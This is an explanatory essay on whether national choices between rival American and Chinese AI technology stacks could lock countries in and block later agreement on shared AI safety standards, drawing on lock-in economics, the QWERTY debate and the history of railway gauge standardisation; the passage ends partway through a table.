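# Could lock-in to rival AI platforms prevent later agreement on shared safety standards?

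## What does it mean to say that AI platform choices could close off shared safety standards?

An AI service depends on several layers: chips, the software that runs them, cloud data centres, a trained model, and the applications people use. A platform is any layer, or bundle of layers, from one supplier or country that others build on. American and Chinese companies sell rival platforms, and their governments have different safety rules. Other countries are now deciding which platforms to build on. Some analysts think these decisions reinforce themselves, so that countries on different platforms will soon be unable to agree on common safety standards.

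Malaysia faces such a decision. In September 2026, its government was evaluating Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, chips built for AI, for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million). Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, also reported that the number of chips was unclear and that the government had announced no supplier. State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, which is meant to keep sensitive government information inside the country. A purchase would be the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese accelerators over American ones, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. It would also go against a US warning about the Ascend 910C, according to Stan (2026) in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*.

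Suppose the ministry in charge buys the Huawei chips, sets up a cloud on them and picks a model to go with it. Five years later, a group of governments agrees on an international safety standard for AI and asks Malaysia to adopt it. By then, programmers have tuned their software to those chips, other agencies have connected their databases, and the staff know one set of tools. The ministry might still be able to adopt the standard at once, or only after a few years, or only at great expense, or not at all. In much of the public argument, people don't distinguish between these possibilities.

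The changes the ministry would have to make depend on which layers the standard covers. Washington wants to export the layers as a package, and a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), lists them as hardware, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity measures and applications for fields such as healthcare and education. Few countries can supply all of these themselves. *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), argues that near monopolies exist at every layer and that states other than the United States and China can only choose between forms of "managed dependency".

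A safety standard is a stated requirement for testing, securing, reporting on or limiting an AI system, and it may be voluntary or legally binding. Recent American practice has an example of each of the first three:

- Testing: on 29 September 2026 President Trump and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia signed a voluntary pledge in which the companies promised to strengthen safety management through independent evaluation, among other means. The account comes from a Chinese journal, in 文化纵横's *特朗普用“超级智能”取代“人工智能”, 难掩AI发展最尴尬的三个真相* (2026).
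- Security: the US government's AI Action Plan wants federal agencies to help along export deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", a phrase quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.
- Reporting: a 2023 presidential order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government. The requirement lapsed after a change of administration, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts.

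These requirements involve different layers of the stack. An outside evaluator mostly needs access to the model, while a security requirement can extend down to the data centre and the chip. A company can write a report whatever hardware it uses. So whether Malaysia could adopt the standard depends on which requirement is in question, even for one ministry with one set of chips.

### The claim as a chain

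At full strength, the claim is that platform choices made now will put shared safety standards out of reach. To get there, one has to hold four things:

1. Users become locked in to a stack, meaning that they stay because leaving would cost them more than they would gain, even if an alternative is better.
2. The stack brings particular safety rules with it.
3. The rules of different stacks are incompatible.
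4. Nobody can undo the incompatibility later.

These four conditions are lock-in, bundling, incompatibility and permanence, and the conclusion needs all of them. Without lock-in, the Malaysian ministry can move to another supplier when the standard arrives. Without bundling, it can keep the Huawei chips and still adopt the standard. If the rules are compatible, it can follow both sets. If someone can undo the incompatibility, the standard comes late, which is bad, but it is not prevented. Needing all four conditions also makes the conclusion less likely than it may seem. Someone who gives each condition an 80 per cent chance, assuming the previous ones hold, should give all four together about a 41 per cent chance (0.8 to the fourth power).

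None of the links is a yes-or-no matter, either.

Take lock-in. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) makes the case for it with a formal model in which customers of the dominant model providers face a switching cost, the price of moving to someone else. The paper adds that public procurement is poorly suited to evaluating AI systems, so government buyers put little pressure on suppliers even before they are stuck with them. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) presses the same worry on behalf of African governments, for whom infrastructure and governance arrangements will be hard to reverse once in place. On the other side, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) splits lock-in by its source. Where the obstacle was only the labour of migration, AI agents can do the labour and the lock-in "evaporates". What survives is data that the customer can't export, and partners who refuse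 to move too. If that is right, the ministry's rewritten software matters less in 2031 than its ties to other agencies. Nor is it clear yet how much power suppliers will have. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, published in December, calls the structure of the AI market "not settled" and sketches four futures for it, from one in which models are as interchangeable as off-patent drugs to one that a few giant companies own. (Why adoption should feed on itself at all is a matter for the theory of increasing returns, in which each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next.)

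The US government openly supports bundling. The order behind its export programme, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), sets the aim that American "technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". To that end, the White House invites groups of companies to propose whole packages, from chips and servers to cloud services and networking. But an exporter's wish for buyers to adopt its rules along with its chips doesn't mean they will. Malaysia's wish to keep government data at home is its own and doesn't depend on which supplier wins. Rules can also change while the technology stays the same. The American reporting requirement of 2023 came and went with the administration, and no one had to change a chip or a cloud service. A country can also join a supply bloc and still write its own testing law. Pax Silica, a coalition that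 the US State Department launched in December 2025, had 24 signatories by June 2026, according to The Loop's *Who moves next in the global AI race?*, and it deals with semiconductors, minerals, energy and computing infrastructure.

Bundling looks strongest at the model layer. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that leave lasting traces in how later models behave. Company or national policy enters a model when developers choose its training data, the constraints they add after training, and which instructions take priority. For example, some Chinese models refuse to answer politically sensitive questions, which is consistent with Chinese content rules. A ministry that adopts such a model also imports a rule about political speech, but we can infer little from that rule about whether outside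 evaluators could test the model for, say, help with cyberattacks.

Two rules are incompatible only if obeying one means breaking the other. For example, one government might require that foreign evaluators see a system's records while another forbids those records to leave the country. People often mistake lesser differences for conflicts. If one authority demands a test that another doesn't, a supplier can pay to run both authorities' tests. The authorities could also agree to accept each other's certificates while keeping different rules, which is called mutual recognition. True conflicts will probably arise in some areas and not in others. *Global, selective, or both?* rejects the choice between cooperating with everyone and cooperating only with like-minded countries, because incentives differ from one AI issue to the next. Conditions also differ between hardware and software. García-Herrero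 (2026) argues in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* that governments can ring-fence hardware supply chains but that the software layer is too porous for a clean break.

Much of the trouble with discussing permanence comes from the vocabulary. Path dependence means that earlier choices change the cost or likelihood of later ones. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats lock-in as a stricter form of this, in which a past choice leaves the alternatives effectively inaccessible. Jedlička uses a milder definition, closer to the sense in the list above, in which lock-in makes choices "difficult to reverse". A writer can therefore show that users are locked in by the milder definition and leave readers believing that the alternatives are gone. That stronger claim is better called foreclosure, and it needs separate evidence.

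The chain doesn't cover cases where governments fail to agree on safety standards without any lock-in, because they distrust each other or would rather let others bear the burden. On 26 September 2026 the United States and China announced that they would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a next session planned for November, as 文化纵横 reports. If those talks fail over Taiwan or tariffs, shared standards will suffer for reasons unrelated to anyone's choice of chips.

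### "The AI triad"

The fullest published statement of the claim is *The AI triad*, a seven-page policy article by Lin, Hua and Ying (2026) of South China Normal University. They compare China, the United States and the European Union and find three "fundamentally divergent development paradigms" that are creating "irreversible technological path dependencies". They see fragmentation in system design, computing infrastructure, where talent is located and what people use AI for. They therefore expect more divergence and call for "managed coexistence".

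ScienceBlog's *Three AI Superpowers Are Developing Incompatible Technologies That May Never Converge* describes the study at greater length. The study compared policy documents from Washington, Brussels and Beijing with benchmark scores for 13 major models, data on the semiconductor supply chain, patent filings, and publication records from nearly 500,000 research papers. It found that the United States leads in large general-purpose models and attracts about 68 per cent of top-tier AI researchers. China produces about 40 per cent of AI research publications and excels at deploying AI on a large scale, but its leading chipmaker, SMIC, can manufacture only at 7 nanometres, two to three years behind Taiwan's TSMC, which manufactures at 3. Europe has a near monopoly in the most advanced chipmaking machines through ASML, and concentrates on regulation.

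This evidence of divergence is fairly persuasive. *Triadic Contest* (Cai, 2026), from Fudan University, also describes three competing governance paradigms. However, some of the numbers are evidence against divergence. On the study's composite benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 95, Anthropic's Claude 3 scores 94, the Chinese model Qwen2.5 scores 90 and the French Mistral Large 2 scores 89, a spread of only six points across three supposedly incompatible systems. The researchers could also score all four models on one scale, which is roughly what a shared safety test would have to do, although a real safety evaluation may need deeper access to a model than a benchmark does. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence for a forecast about decades.

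The researchers infer that platform choices are irreversible. As ScienceBlog relays their argument, the costs of switching become prohibitive after a region commits to an approach, because chip factories take three to five years to build, research cultures take decades to grow, and regulatory frameworks create institutional inertia. These obstacles are real, but a factory that takes five years to build implies a five-year delay, and only for a country that wants to make its own chips. Malaysia could replace Huawei's chips with Nvidia's without building a factory. It would have to buy the chips, if the seller's government allowed it, and then adapt its software. Research cultures have even less to do with whether a ministry can accept an outside test. Regulatory inertia does directly affect shared standards, but it depends less on platforms than the other obstacles do. Evidence of irreversibility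 would include records of users who tried to switch and couldn't, or of regulators who tried to align their rules and couldn't because of the technology. Benchmark scores, patents and publication counts don't provide that evidence.

The study's three scenarios for the next five years also cast doubt on the word "irreversible", because two of them include some coordination. In the first, divergence speeds up until the systems are incompatible, which is expensive and disruptive for any organisation that works in all three regions. In the second, the regions compete within limits and share some technical standards in areas such as safety research. In the third, a major AI accident or a geopolitical crisis forces them into rapid and perhaps chaotic coordination. The researchers also think that the "Brussels effect", in which multinational companies apply EU rules everywhere because one system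 is simpler than several, could work for AI as it did for data protection. They recommend minimum interoperability standards and a shared safety research agenda, which suggests they think both are still possible.

A more charitable reading is that only the technology is irreversible. Chips and models would stay different for good, but rules might still converge. The abstract fits this reading, since Lin and colleagues write of "substantial challenges" to global standardisation and safety governance, while "may never converge" comes from ScienceBlog's headline. But on this reading, the argument that platform choices could close off shared standards depends mostly on bundling and incompatibility, and evidence that technologies differ can't establish either of them.

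The researchers suggest that decisions in the next 24 to 36 months will probably determine the shape of AI development for decades. The article went online on 9 January 2026, so the window would close between January 2028 and January 2029. This time frame is a judgement about politics, perhaps a good one, and isn't derived from any quantity in the data.

### Delayed, dearer or foreclosed

Convergence means that separate regimes move towards the same requirements, or towards accepting each other's. Platform choices could hinder convergence with three different results, and the Malaysian ministry can illustrate all three.

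Convergence is delayed if the ministry can adopt the standard, but only when its contract ends or its chips are due for replacement. It is more expensive if the ministry can adopt the standard whenever it likes, but must pay for new tests, rewritten software or a second system alongside the first. It is foreclosed if the ministry could not adopt the standard however long it waited or however much it paid. Delay and extra expense often occur together because time and money can be traded for each other. For example, a ministry in a hurry can break its contract and pay the penalty.

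Lock-in could delay agreement on shared standards, make it more expensive, or rule it out, and each claim needs different evidence. Replacement cycles, contract terms and the time legislatures take to act are evidence about delay. What users paid when they switched platforms is evidence about expense. It is much harder to show that agreement has been ruled out, because a high switching cost may fall later, and the fact that nobody has switched yet doesn't prove that switching is impossible. The closest case in practice is a switching cost so far above the benefit that no government would ever pay it, though a serious accident could raise the benefit overnight.

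A delay can still close off a shared standard as completely as a permanent barrier would. If a standard has to be in force before some event to work, for instance before developers release a system that no one can recall, then agreeing on it three years after that event is too late.

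## How does a technology become locked in?

The standard economic model of lock-in comes from W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Four leading journals rejected it over six years before it was published, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. Until then, most economists believed that markets choose the best technology. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur with showing that markets may not do so when there are increasing returns.

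### Arthur's model

In the model, buyers are replacing an old technology with one of two new ones, A and B. They buy one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, in an order nobody can predict. Half of them (R types) would choose A if nothing else mattered, and the other half (S types) would choose B. Each buyer takes whichever technology is better for them that day and keeps it for good.

What a technology offers has two parts: the buyer's own preference, and a benefit that grows with the number of earlier adopters. For an R type:

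- A is worth a + r × n_A
- B is worth b + r × n_B

Here a and b are the R type's own valuations, with a larger than b. The numbers of earlier adopters are n_A and n_B, and r is the value each of them adds. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), the working paper behind the article, gives two reasons why r might be positive. Engineers improve a technology as they gain experience with it. And if the technology is a standard, much of its benefit comes from other people using it too.

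An R type gives up A when b + r × n_B is larger than a + r × n_A. Moving the terms around gives the barrier:

n_B − n_A > (a − b) / r

Suppose a = 10, b = 8 and r = 0.1. The barrier is then (10 − 8) / 0.1, a lead of 20. If B is 15 ahead, its extra following is worth only 1.5 to the next R type, who still buys A. If B is 21 ahead, the extra following is worth 2.1, which outweighs the R type's preference for A, so the R type buys B. S types already buy B, so every later buyer adds to B's lead.

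If the S types have mirror-image preferences, A takes the market once it is more than 20 buyers ahead, and B takes it if B gets that far ahead. Until then, each new buyer is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one, so one of them eventually wins. With a threshold of 20, this takes about 400 buyers on average, roughly the square of the threshold. A and B start with equal chances, but a lead of 10 gives A a three-in-four chance of taking the market.

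Lock-in requires increasing returns. If r is zero, buyers follow their own preferences and each technology ends up with about half the market. If r is negative, as with hydroelectric power once the good dam sites are gone, buyers shift towards whichever technology is behind, and the market again splits evenly.

In this example lock-in does little harm. After 1,000 adoptions of B, an R type gets 108 from it, compared with 110 from A if everyone had bought A instead. S types get 2 more than they would have if everyone had bought A. Arthur gives another example with a worse outcome. A is worth 10 to its first adopter and B only 4, but B improves faster as people adopt it. Everyone buys A, though B would have served a large population better. As the first example shows, users can be locked in to a technology that is no worse than the alternative, so lock-in alone doesn't show that anyone made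 a mistake.

In Arthur's model, lock-in makes later convergence more expensive without ruling it out. At any given date, a finite subsidy would reverse the outcome, but the amount needed rises the longer one waits. An R type gets 3 more from B than from A when B is 50 ahead, and 18 more when B is 200 ahead. A subsidy of 4 for buyers of A would therefore win back the R types at a lead of 50 but not at 200. A subsidy of 1 would change nothing in either case, which is why Arthur thinks small taxes and subsidies cannot shift a locked-in market. Large subsidies can, but he warns that they may swing the whole market over to the other side.

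The model's result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that buyers never choose again. The model shows lock-in only among new buyers, who all end up choosing the same technology, and leaves out existing users who might switch. The second is that the benefit of a larger following never stops growing. Arthur points out that if it levels off, both technologies can survive. In the worked example, suppose that only the first 15 adopters add anything. B's following is then worth at most 1.5, less than the R types' preference of 2 for A, so no R type ever chooses B. Anyone who argues that AI platforms lock users in therefore needs to show that the ten-thousandth user still makes the platform more valuable to the next one.

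### Gateways

Incompatible technologies can also be made to work together. In a 1988 paper on the history of electricity supply, Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn called a device that does this a gateway. Examples include adapters and software that converts files from one format to another.

Arthur remarks that switching barriers still appear when the payoff to one technology depends partly on how many people use the other. A small extension of his model, meant only as an illustration, shows where they go. Let a gateway pass on a fraction g of the other network's benefit. An R type now gets a + r × (n_A + g × n_B) from A, and b + r × (n_B + g × n_A) from B. The barrier becomes:

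n_B − n_A > (a − b) / (r × (1 − g))

With the same numbers as before and g = 0.8, the barrier is a lead of 100 (2 divided by 0.02). At g = 1, network size no longer affects the choice, so buyers follow their own preferences and lock-in disappears.

| Fraction passed on (g) | Lead needed for lock-in | Average number of buyers before lock-in | Chance that a technology 10 ahead takes the market |
|---|---|---|---|
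| 0 | 20 | about 400 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 40 | about 1,600 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 100 | about 10,000 | 55% |
| 1 | none | never happens | neither takes it |

An imperfect gateway therefore helps more than one might expect. At g = 0.8, the barrier is five times as high, but the market stays open about 25 times as long, and an early lead matters much less.

A gateway can also reopen a market that has already locked in. If B leads by L, the R types return to A once g exceeds 1 − 20/L. The gateway must pass on more than 90 per cent of the benefit if the lead is 200, and more than 98 per cent if it is 1,000, so a gateway introduced late, after the lead has grown, has to be very good.

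This result has limits. The formula treats the gateway as free, but real converters cost money and lose some of what they convert. A gateway may also carry only some benefits, so that two systems can exchange data while their users' skills remain useless on the other system. A supplier with a comfortable lead also has little reason to build one. Still, gateways matter a great deal for the claim about safety standards, because they let people cooperate without first choosing the same technology. Mutual recognition of certificates is a legal gateway.

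### Expectations, inertia and switching costs

Unlike Arthur's buyers, who look only at the past, real buyers also consider which technology other people will choose. This matters most when a product has a network effect, meaning that one person's use of it makes it more valuable to others. In *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, Puffert credits Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro with analysing such effects and gives railways as an example, since a track gauge is worth more to a railway if its neighbours use it too.

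In Katz and Shapiro's work, buyers' expectations about how large each network will become can be self-fulfilling, so B can win because everyone expects it to. Buyers who look ahead can therefore still get locked in, and Arthur agrees that looking ahead can make lock-in worse. Katz and Shapiro also consider technologies with an owner, or sponsor, that can sell below cost at first to attract users and earn the money back later. This can help a good technology that started late catch up, or entrench a poor one whose sponsor is rich. Governments that subsidise exports of a national AI stack are sponsors in this sense.

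Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked in 1985 whether users who have standardised on one technology might fail to move to a better one, a failure they called excess inertia. If the users want the same thing and know it, they move, but if each is unsure about the others, they may not. Suppose two ministries use the same old system. Each would gain 3 if both moved to a new one, and would lose 2 if it moved alone. Each should go first only if it thinks the other is more than 40 per cent likely to follow. If both put the chance at 30 per cent, both keep the old system, even though both would gain by moving together.

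Neither ministry in this example faces a technical obstacle, and a frank conversation might solve the problem. Farrell and Saloner found that talking helps when the parties' preferences match and is less reliable when they differ. The same seems roughly true of international standards, where summits and published commitments serve partly to tell each government what the others would do.

Farrell and Paul Klemperer later brought switching costs and network effects into one survey. A network effect ties a buyer to other buyers, while a switching cost, such as retraining staff or rewriting software, ties it to its own earlier purchase even if nobody else uses the product. Suppliers who know that customers will find it hard to leave tend to compete fiercely for new ones with low opening prices, then charge more afterwards. A buyer that expects this can ask for protection, such as a short contract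 or a right to export its data, before it signs, when it has much more bargaining power.

The Malaysian ministry needs a different remedy for each problem. It can pay a switching cost from its own budget without asking anyone. If it stays because every other agency uses the same system, that money won't help much. It needs the other agencies to move too, or a gateway between the old and new systems.

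### The QWERTY dispute

The typewriter comes up in most arguments about whether lock-in does real damage. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) asked why the top row of letters on a computer keyboard still spelled QWERTYUIOP when nothing about how computers work required it.

His story begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose typewriter jammed when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the alphabetical keyboard by trial and error until the machine jammed less, and the arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. Sales were poor. At the start of the 1880s there can't have been many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival makers had found mechanisms that avoided the jamming. Some of them sold an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row, DHIATENSOR, was enough to write over 70 per cent of English words.

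Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers had fitted it to the Remington keyboard from the outset. Employers bought the machine that typists knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same keyboard. David identifies three conditions that locked this in: keyboards and skills had to match, a keyboard became cheaper to use as it spread, and typists could not easily undo their training. Makers could change the keys on a machine at little cost, so they adapted to the typists, and by about 1905 even the firms with better mechanisms offered QWERTY. The side that can change more cheaply is the one that adapts, so one would want to know which side that is before predicting what happens to an AI stack.

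David also made a more debatable claim, that the market had settled on "the wrong system". August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented a rival layout in 1936, and according to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that the gain in efficiency repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the typing experiments, the ergonomic studies and the record of competition between early keyboards. They found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout, and concluded that it was about as good as the alternatives.

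The ten-day figure looks doubtful even without the archives. David argues that employers didn't retrain their typists because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. That makes sense if training takes a year to pay off, but if it takes ten days, an employer would recover its money before most typists could leave. Deirdre McCloskey, another economic historian, similarly asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to change. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) called this argument circular because it assumes that markets correct any failure worth correcting. He is right that a firm's profits don't measure society's losses. But a firm with 3,000 typists can retrain them without anyone else's cooperation, so its failure to do so is decent evidence that the gain was small.

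More recent work suggests that QWERTY was less of an accident than the story implies, and it was an excellent design for the typewriter of 1873. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that Sholes deliberately put letters that seldom occur together on neighbouring typebars. In their test on Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, jam-prone letter pairs come up 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout on the same machine, about 16 times as often.

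This counts against the idea that QWERTY won by luck, but it is weaker evidence on whether people kept it too long, since they kept using the keyboard after the jamming problem went away. Arthur had described this as the most common pattern in practice: people adopt a technology for good reasons, conditions change, and by then too much else depends on it.

Experiments haven't settled the matter. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory experiments in which people repeatedly chose between competing platforms. In sixty runs, the players never got stuck on the worse platform, even when it had a large head start (quoted in Klein, *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, 2009). Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets (Jane Takes On History, *Battle of the Keys*, 2021). Bozzo (2009) objected that their set-up didn't really contain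 increasing returns in David's sense, so it was no surprise that nobody got stuck. If he is right, the result is evidence about how a few attentive players coordinate, which is still of some interest when the players are governments.

The economist Brad DeLong countered that even if nobody knows which keyboard is better, the market has failed at one of its jobs, because somebody should have found out after more than a century. His Story Is Bunk's *In the Church of Path Dependence* (2013) reproduces this argument in order to attack it. The criticism seems a bit unfair in the case of keyboards, where the stakes are low and finding out is expensive. The same criticism of AI platforms would be more serious if buyers had no way of learning which of them was safer.

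QWERTY illustrates well how a standard can sustain itself, but it is poor evidence that markets get stuck with bad standards.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, thought that the whole literature was trading on an ambiguity. Writers gave examples of choices with lasting effects, which are everywhere, and readers came away believing in lasting errors that someone could have prevented. To keep these apart they distinguished three degrees:

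- First degree: an early choice has lasting effects, and does no harm. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life.
- Second degree: the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known it at the time. People regret it, and given what they knew they didn't choose badly.
- Third degree: the choice is inferior, people knew or could have known it, and a feasible way of doing better existed. Only this is a remediable failure.

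Liebowitz and Margolis think the third degree is rare. If a better path is known and worth the cost of reaching, someone can make money by leading people to it. In Arthur's example, where B starts badly and improves quickly, the owner of B can pay early adopters to join and recover the payments from later ones. Since B creates more value in the end, its owner can outbid the owner of A. The market goes wrong only if somebody knows that B is better but fails to profit from it, and buyers know only what they would get today. Liebowitz and Margolis call these "very restrictive conditions", and cite the video recorder, where VHS overtook Betamax within months although Betamax had already been on sale for two years.

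David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that the critics were addressing a different question. He and Arthur used "lock-in" to mean that a system has entered a state it won't leave unless something from outside disturbs it. That state may be the best available, no worse than the others, or one that everybody regrets, so lock-in does not by itself imply inefficiency. He also thought the present-day version of the third degree was nearly empty by definition, because if everyone would be better off after paying all the costs of moving, rational people would already have moved.

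David's other objections have more practical weight. One is that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on the economist Oliver Williamson's idea of remediability but leave out his distinction between remedies that private parties can arrange and those that need a public authority. Another is that they count staying on a bad path as efficient if leaving costs more than it gains. David asks why that cost exists and whether earlier foresight would have avoided it. His example is the millennium bug, the two-digit dates in old software that threatened to fail in the year 2000. Each repair was sensible when firms made it, but the total bill, which David put at $300 billion, was a deferred cost of earlier decisions.

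In a comment on Neil Kay's paper about QWERTY, quoted in *His Story Is Bunk*, Arthur wrote that the correct question is "whether economic markets can lock in to inferior outcomes". Even if QWERTY turned out to be a fine keyboard, that would not settle the question.

The two camps disagree more about the burden of proof than about the mechanism. Liebowitz and Margolis want to see a documented case of avoidable error. David argues that where network effects are strong, economic theory gives no reason to presume that the market chose well, so those who say it did should show it. The historical record favours Liebowitz and Margolis, since the best-known examples of lock-in have held up badly. But their reason for optimism doesn't carry over neatly to safety standards, because it depends on someone being able to profit from correcting the error. The owner of a better video recorder can profit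 from getting people to switch, but nobody owns a shared AI safety standard or can charge everyone it makes safer. Private parties will therefore probably do too little, which leaves the remedy to governments. Governments can coordinate a change more easily than typists could, because there are few of them and they can sign agreements.

The three degrees also apply to the Malaysian ministry. Suppose it buys chips in 2026 and finds in 2031 that they make a new safety standard expensive to adopt. If nobody could have foreseen the standard, the ministry had bad luck, and the lock-in is second-degree. If its advisers told it in 2026 that a cheap contract clause would keep its options open, and it ignored them, the lock-in is third-degree. Warnings about lock-in have been in print for some time, so a government that gets locked in now will find it harder to blame bad luck.

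### Signs of lock-in

Nobody can observe r or g directly, but lock-in should leave traces in the behaviour of users. Three are worth looking for.

One sign of lock-in is that a better rival appears and fails to gain users. The rival must be better for those users, at the price they would pay. New buyers are the most informative group because they have no old system to abandon. If they prefer A but still buy B, as the R types do beyond the barrier, the likely reason is that others use B. If new buyers choose the rival while existing customers keep their old system, the obstacle is more likely to be switching costs.

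Another sign of lock-in is that market shares persist. This is weak evidence on its own, because the leader may have the best product year after year. Galbraith and Kay note that many things which look stuck in time are only cases of slow innovation. The evidence is stronger if shares hardly move after a shock, such as a sharp rise in the leader's price or the release of a much stronger competitor, because something other than quality is then keeping them in place.

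The last is that few users multi-home, or run several competing platforms at once. A firm that already uses two suppliers has done most of the work needed to switch between them and can shift its workload gradually. Widespread multi-homing is therefore good evidence against lock-in, but only for the layer where it occurs. For example, a company may send its queries to four models but keep all its data in one cloud.

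## Have entrenched technical standards been reversed before?

Entrenched technical standards have been reversed several times, although some attempts are still unfinished after more than a century. Three contests over compatibility are especially useful here: railway track width, mobile phone radio systems, and the protocols computers use to exchange data.

### Railway gauge

Gauge is the distance between a track's two rails. Most trains can run on only one gauge, so at a "break of gauge", where two gauges meet, workers have to move the freight to another train or change the wheels. According to *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (Puffert, 2000), North America had nine regions with local standards in the 1860s. Some of these standards were chosen for trivial reasons. Much of Ohio used 4 feet 10 inches because the promoters of an early railway reportedly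 liked the whistle of a locomotive that was for sale, and built their track to fit it. From an average point on the continent's network, a train could reach only 17 or 18 per cent of the track without meeting a break.

By 1890 the figure was 90 per cent. Long-distance traffic had grown, especially in Midwestern grain bound for the coast, which made each break in gauge more costly. Railways coped at first with gateways, such as hoists for swapping wheels and a third rail for trains of another gauge. The Erie Railroad finished laying a third rail along its main line in New York in 1878. More than 20 companies, whose branches off that line totalled 1,500 miles, could then convert when it suited them, while old locomotives stayed in service until they wore out.

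The South, whose gauge was 5 feet, was the last large region to convert. A railway in the interior that changed alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes how the railways managed to move together. Most of the region's track belonged to members of a cartel that fixed freight prices. At their convention in July 1885, the members decided to convert. They settled the plan the following February and stopped their trains on the evening of 30 May 1886. Over the next 36 hours, crews moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. About a week earlier, one railway had rehearsed by converting some 200 miles between Rome, Georgia, and Selma, Alabama, and had sent men from its other divisions to watch and help, according to Chest of Books' *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886*.

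The change was cheap. Gross puts the total at $1.2 million or more, about $31 million in today's money, while Puffert's estimate of $150 a mile would make it nearly $2 million. One railway spent about 1.6 times the direct annual cost of its breaks of gauge, so it could expect to recover the money in under two years. The railways paid for the change and kept the gains. On the shortest route Gross studied, rail freight rose by about 50 per cent and steamship freight fell by about 30 per cent, but total shipments didn't grow and the cartel didn't cut its prices.

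Gross argues that the cartel helped by giving the railways a place to coordinate and confidence that they would recover the cost. But two large lines outside the cartel had already converted, in 1881 and 1885, so the cartel probably explains the speed and scale of the change better than why the South changed at all.

The Southern railways chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, half an inch wider than the standard, because an important northern neighbour used it and trains could run on either gauge. The industry affirmed the exact standard only a decade later. Compatibility required only that the two gauges be close enough, which is easier to agree on than a single number.

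Australia had a much harder time unifying its railway gauges, which *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert 2001) treats as an institutional failure. In the early 1850s the colony of New South Wales chose a gauge of 5 feet 3 inches and persuaded Victoria and South Australia to use it too. New South Wales then hired a new chief engineer, who preferred 4 feet 8½ inches, and switched to that gauge. Victoria had already ordered equipment and asked the British colonial authorities to intervene, but they refused. Fixing the mismatch would have cost £15,000 to £20,000 in 1853. The estimate rose to £2.4 million by 1897 and £12.1 million by 1913, at least 600 times the 1853 figure.

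Australia's separate governments owned the railways and argued for decades over how to split the cost of a standard gauge. A standard-gauge system linked the state capitals only after the national government sponsored new routes between 1957 and 1982. Governments may coordinate more easily than typists, but the Australian colonies still took more than a century, even though there were few of them and they belonged to one country from 1901.

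Spain and Portugal have kept their wider rail gauge. An EU regulation required them to study conversion by July 2026, but both countries declined to convert, which EU rules allow, according to RTP's *Portugal e Espanha recusam mudar rede ferroviária para bitola europeia* (2026). Spain's transport ministry found that converting more than 13,000 kilometres would cost over €20 billion and bring benefits of about €40 million a year (Fernández, 2026, *Asturias apuesta por mejorar las vías de ancho ibérico*). At that rate, recovering the cost would take about 500 years, even without interest.

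*Infraestruturas de Portugal opts to retain Iberian gauge* (Bustos 2026) reports that Portugal's infrastructure manager put the cost of converting almost its whole network at €6.4 billion to €6.9 billion, with 17 to 30 years of works. It gives a figure of €30 billion for Spain. The Portuguese estimate is over €4 million a mile, roughly a thousand times the figure for the American South after inflation. American crews could pull up a few spikes and move the rail over, but nobody rebuilds a busy railway that way now. Portugal also can't sensibly convert before Spain, because its standard-gauge network would be isolated behind Spain's Iberian-gauge one.

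Converting only part of the network would not save much either. The main corridor accounts for 1,500 of the 2,500 kilometres, and converting it would cost €6 billion to €6.5 billion. Portugal would then have to run a split network, with eight terminals for transferring freight and 17 facilities for changing gauge. Transport & Environment's *Tracking Europe's rail infrastructure* (2025) likewise treats gauge changers as too costly to be more than a temporary measure.

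Spain's railways could physically be converted, but of these cases, theirs comes closest to ruling out a common standard. Even so, Spain has moved toward the standard gauge where it was building anyway. It built its high-speed lines to that gauge, and by 2001 it was renewing old track with sleepers that could take either gauge, as Puffert describes.

Puffert also simulated the process with 256 imaginary railways. Each chooses a gauge when it opens, then converts if the gain from matching other lines exceeds the cost. The results depend heavily on that cost:

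| Cost of conversion | Runs that end with a single gauge |
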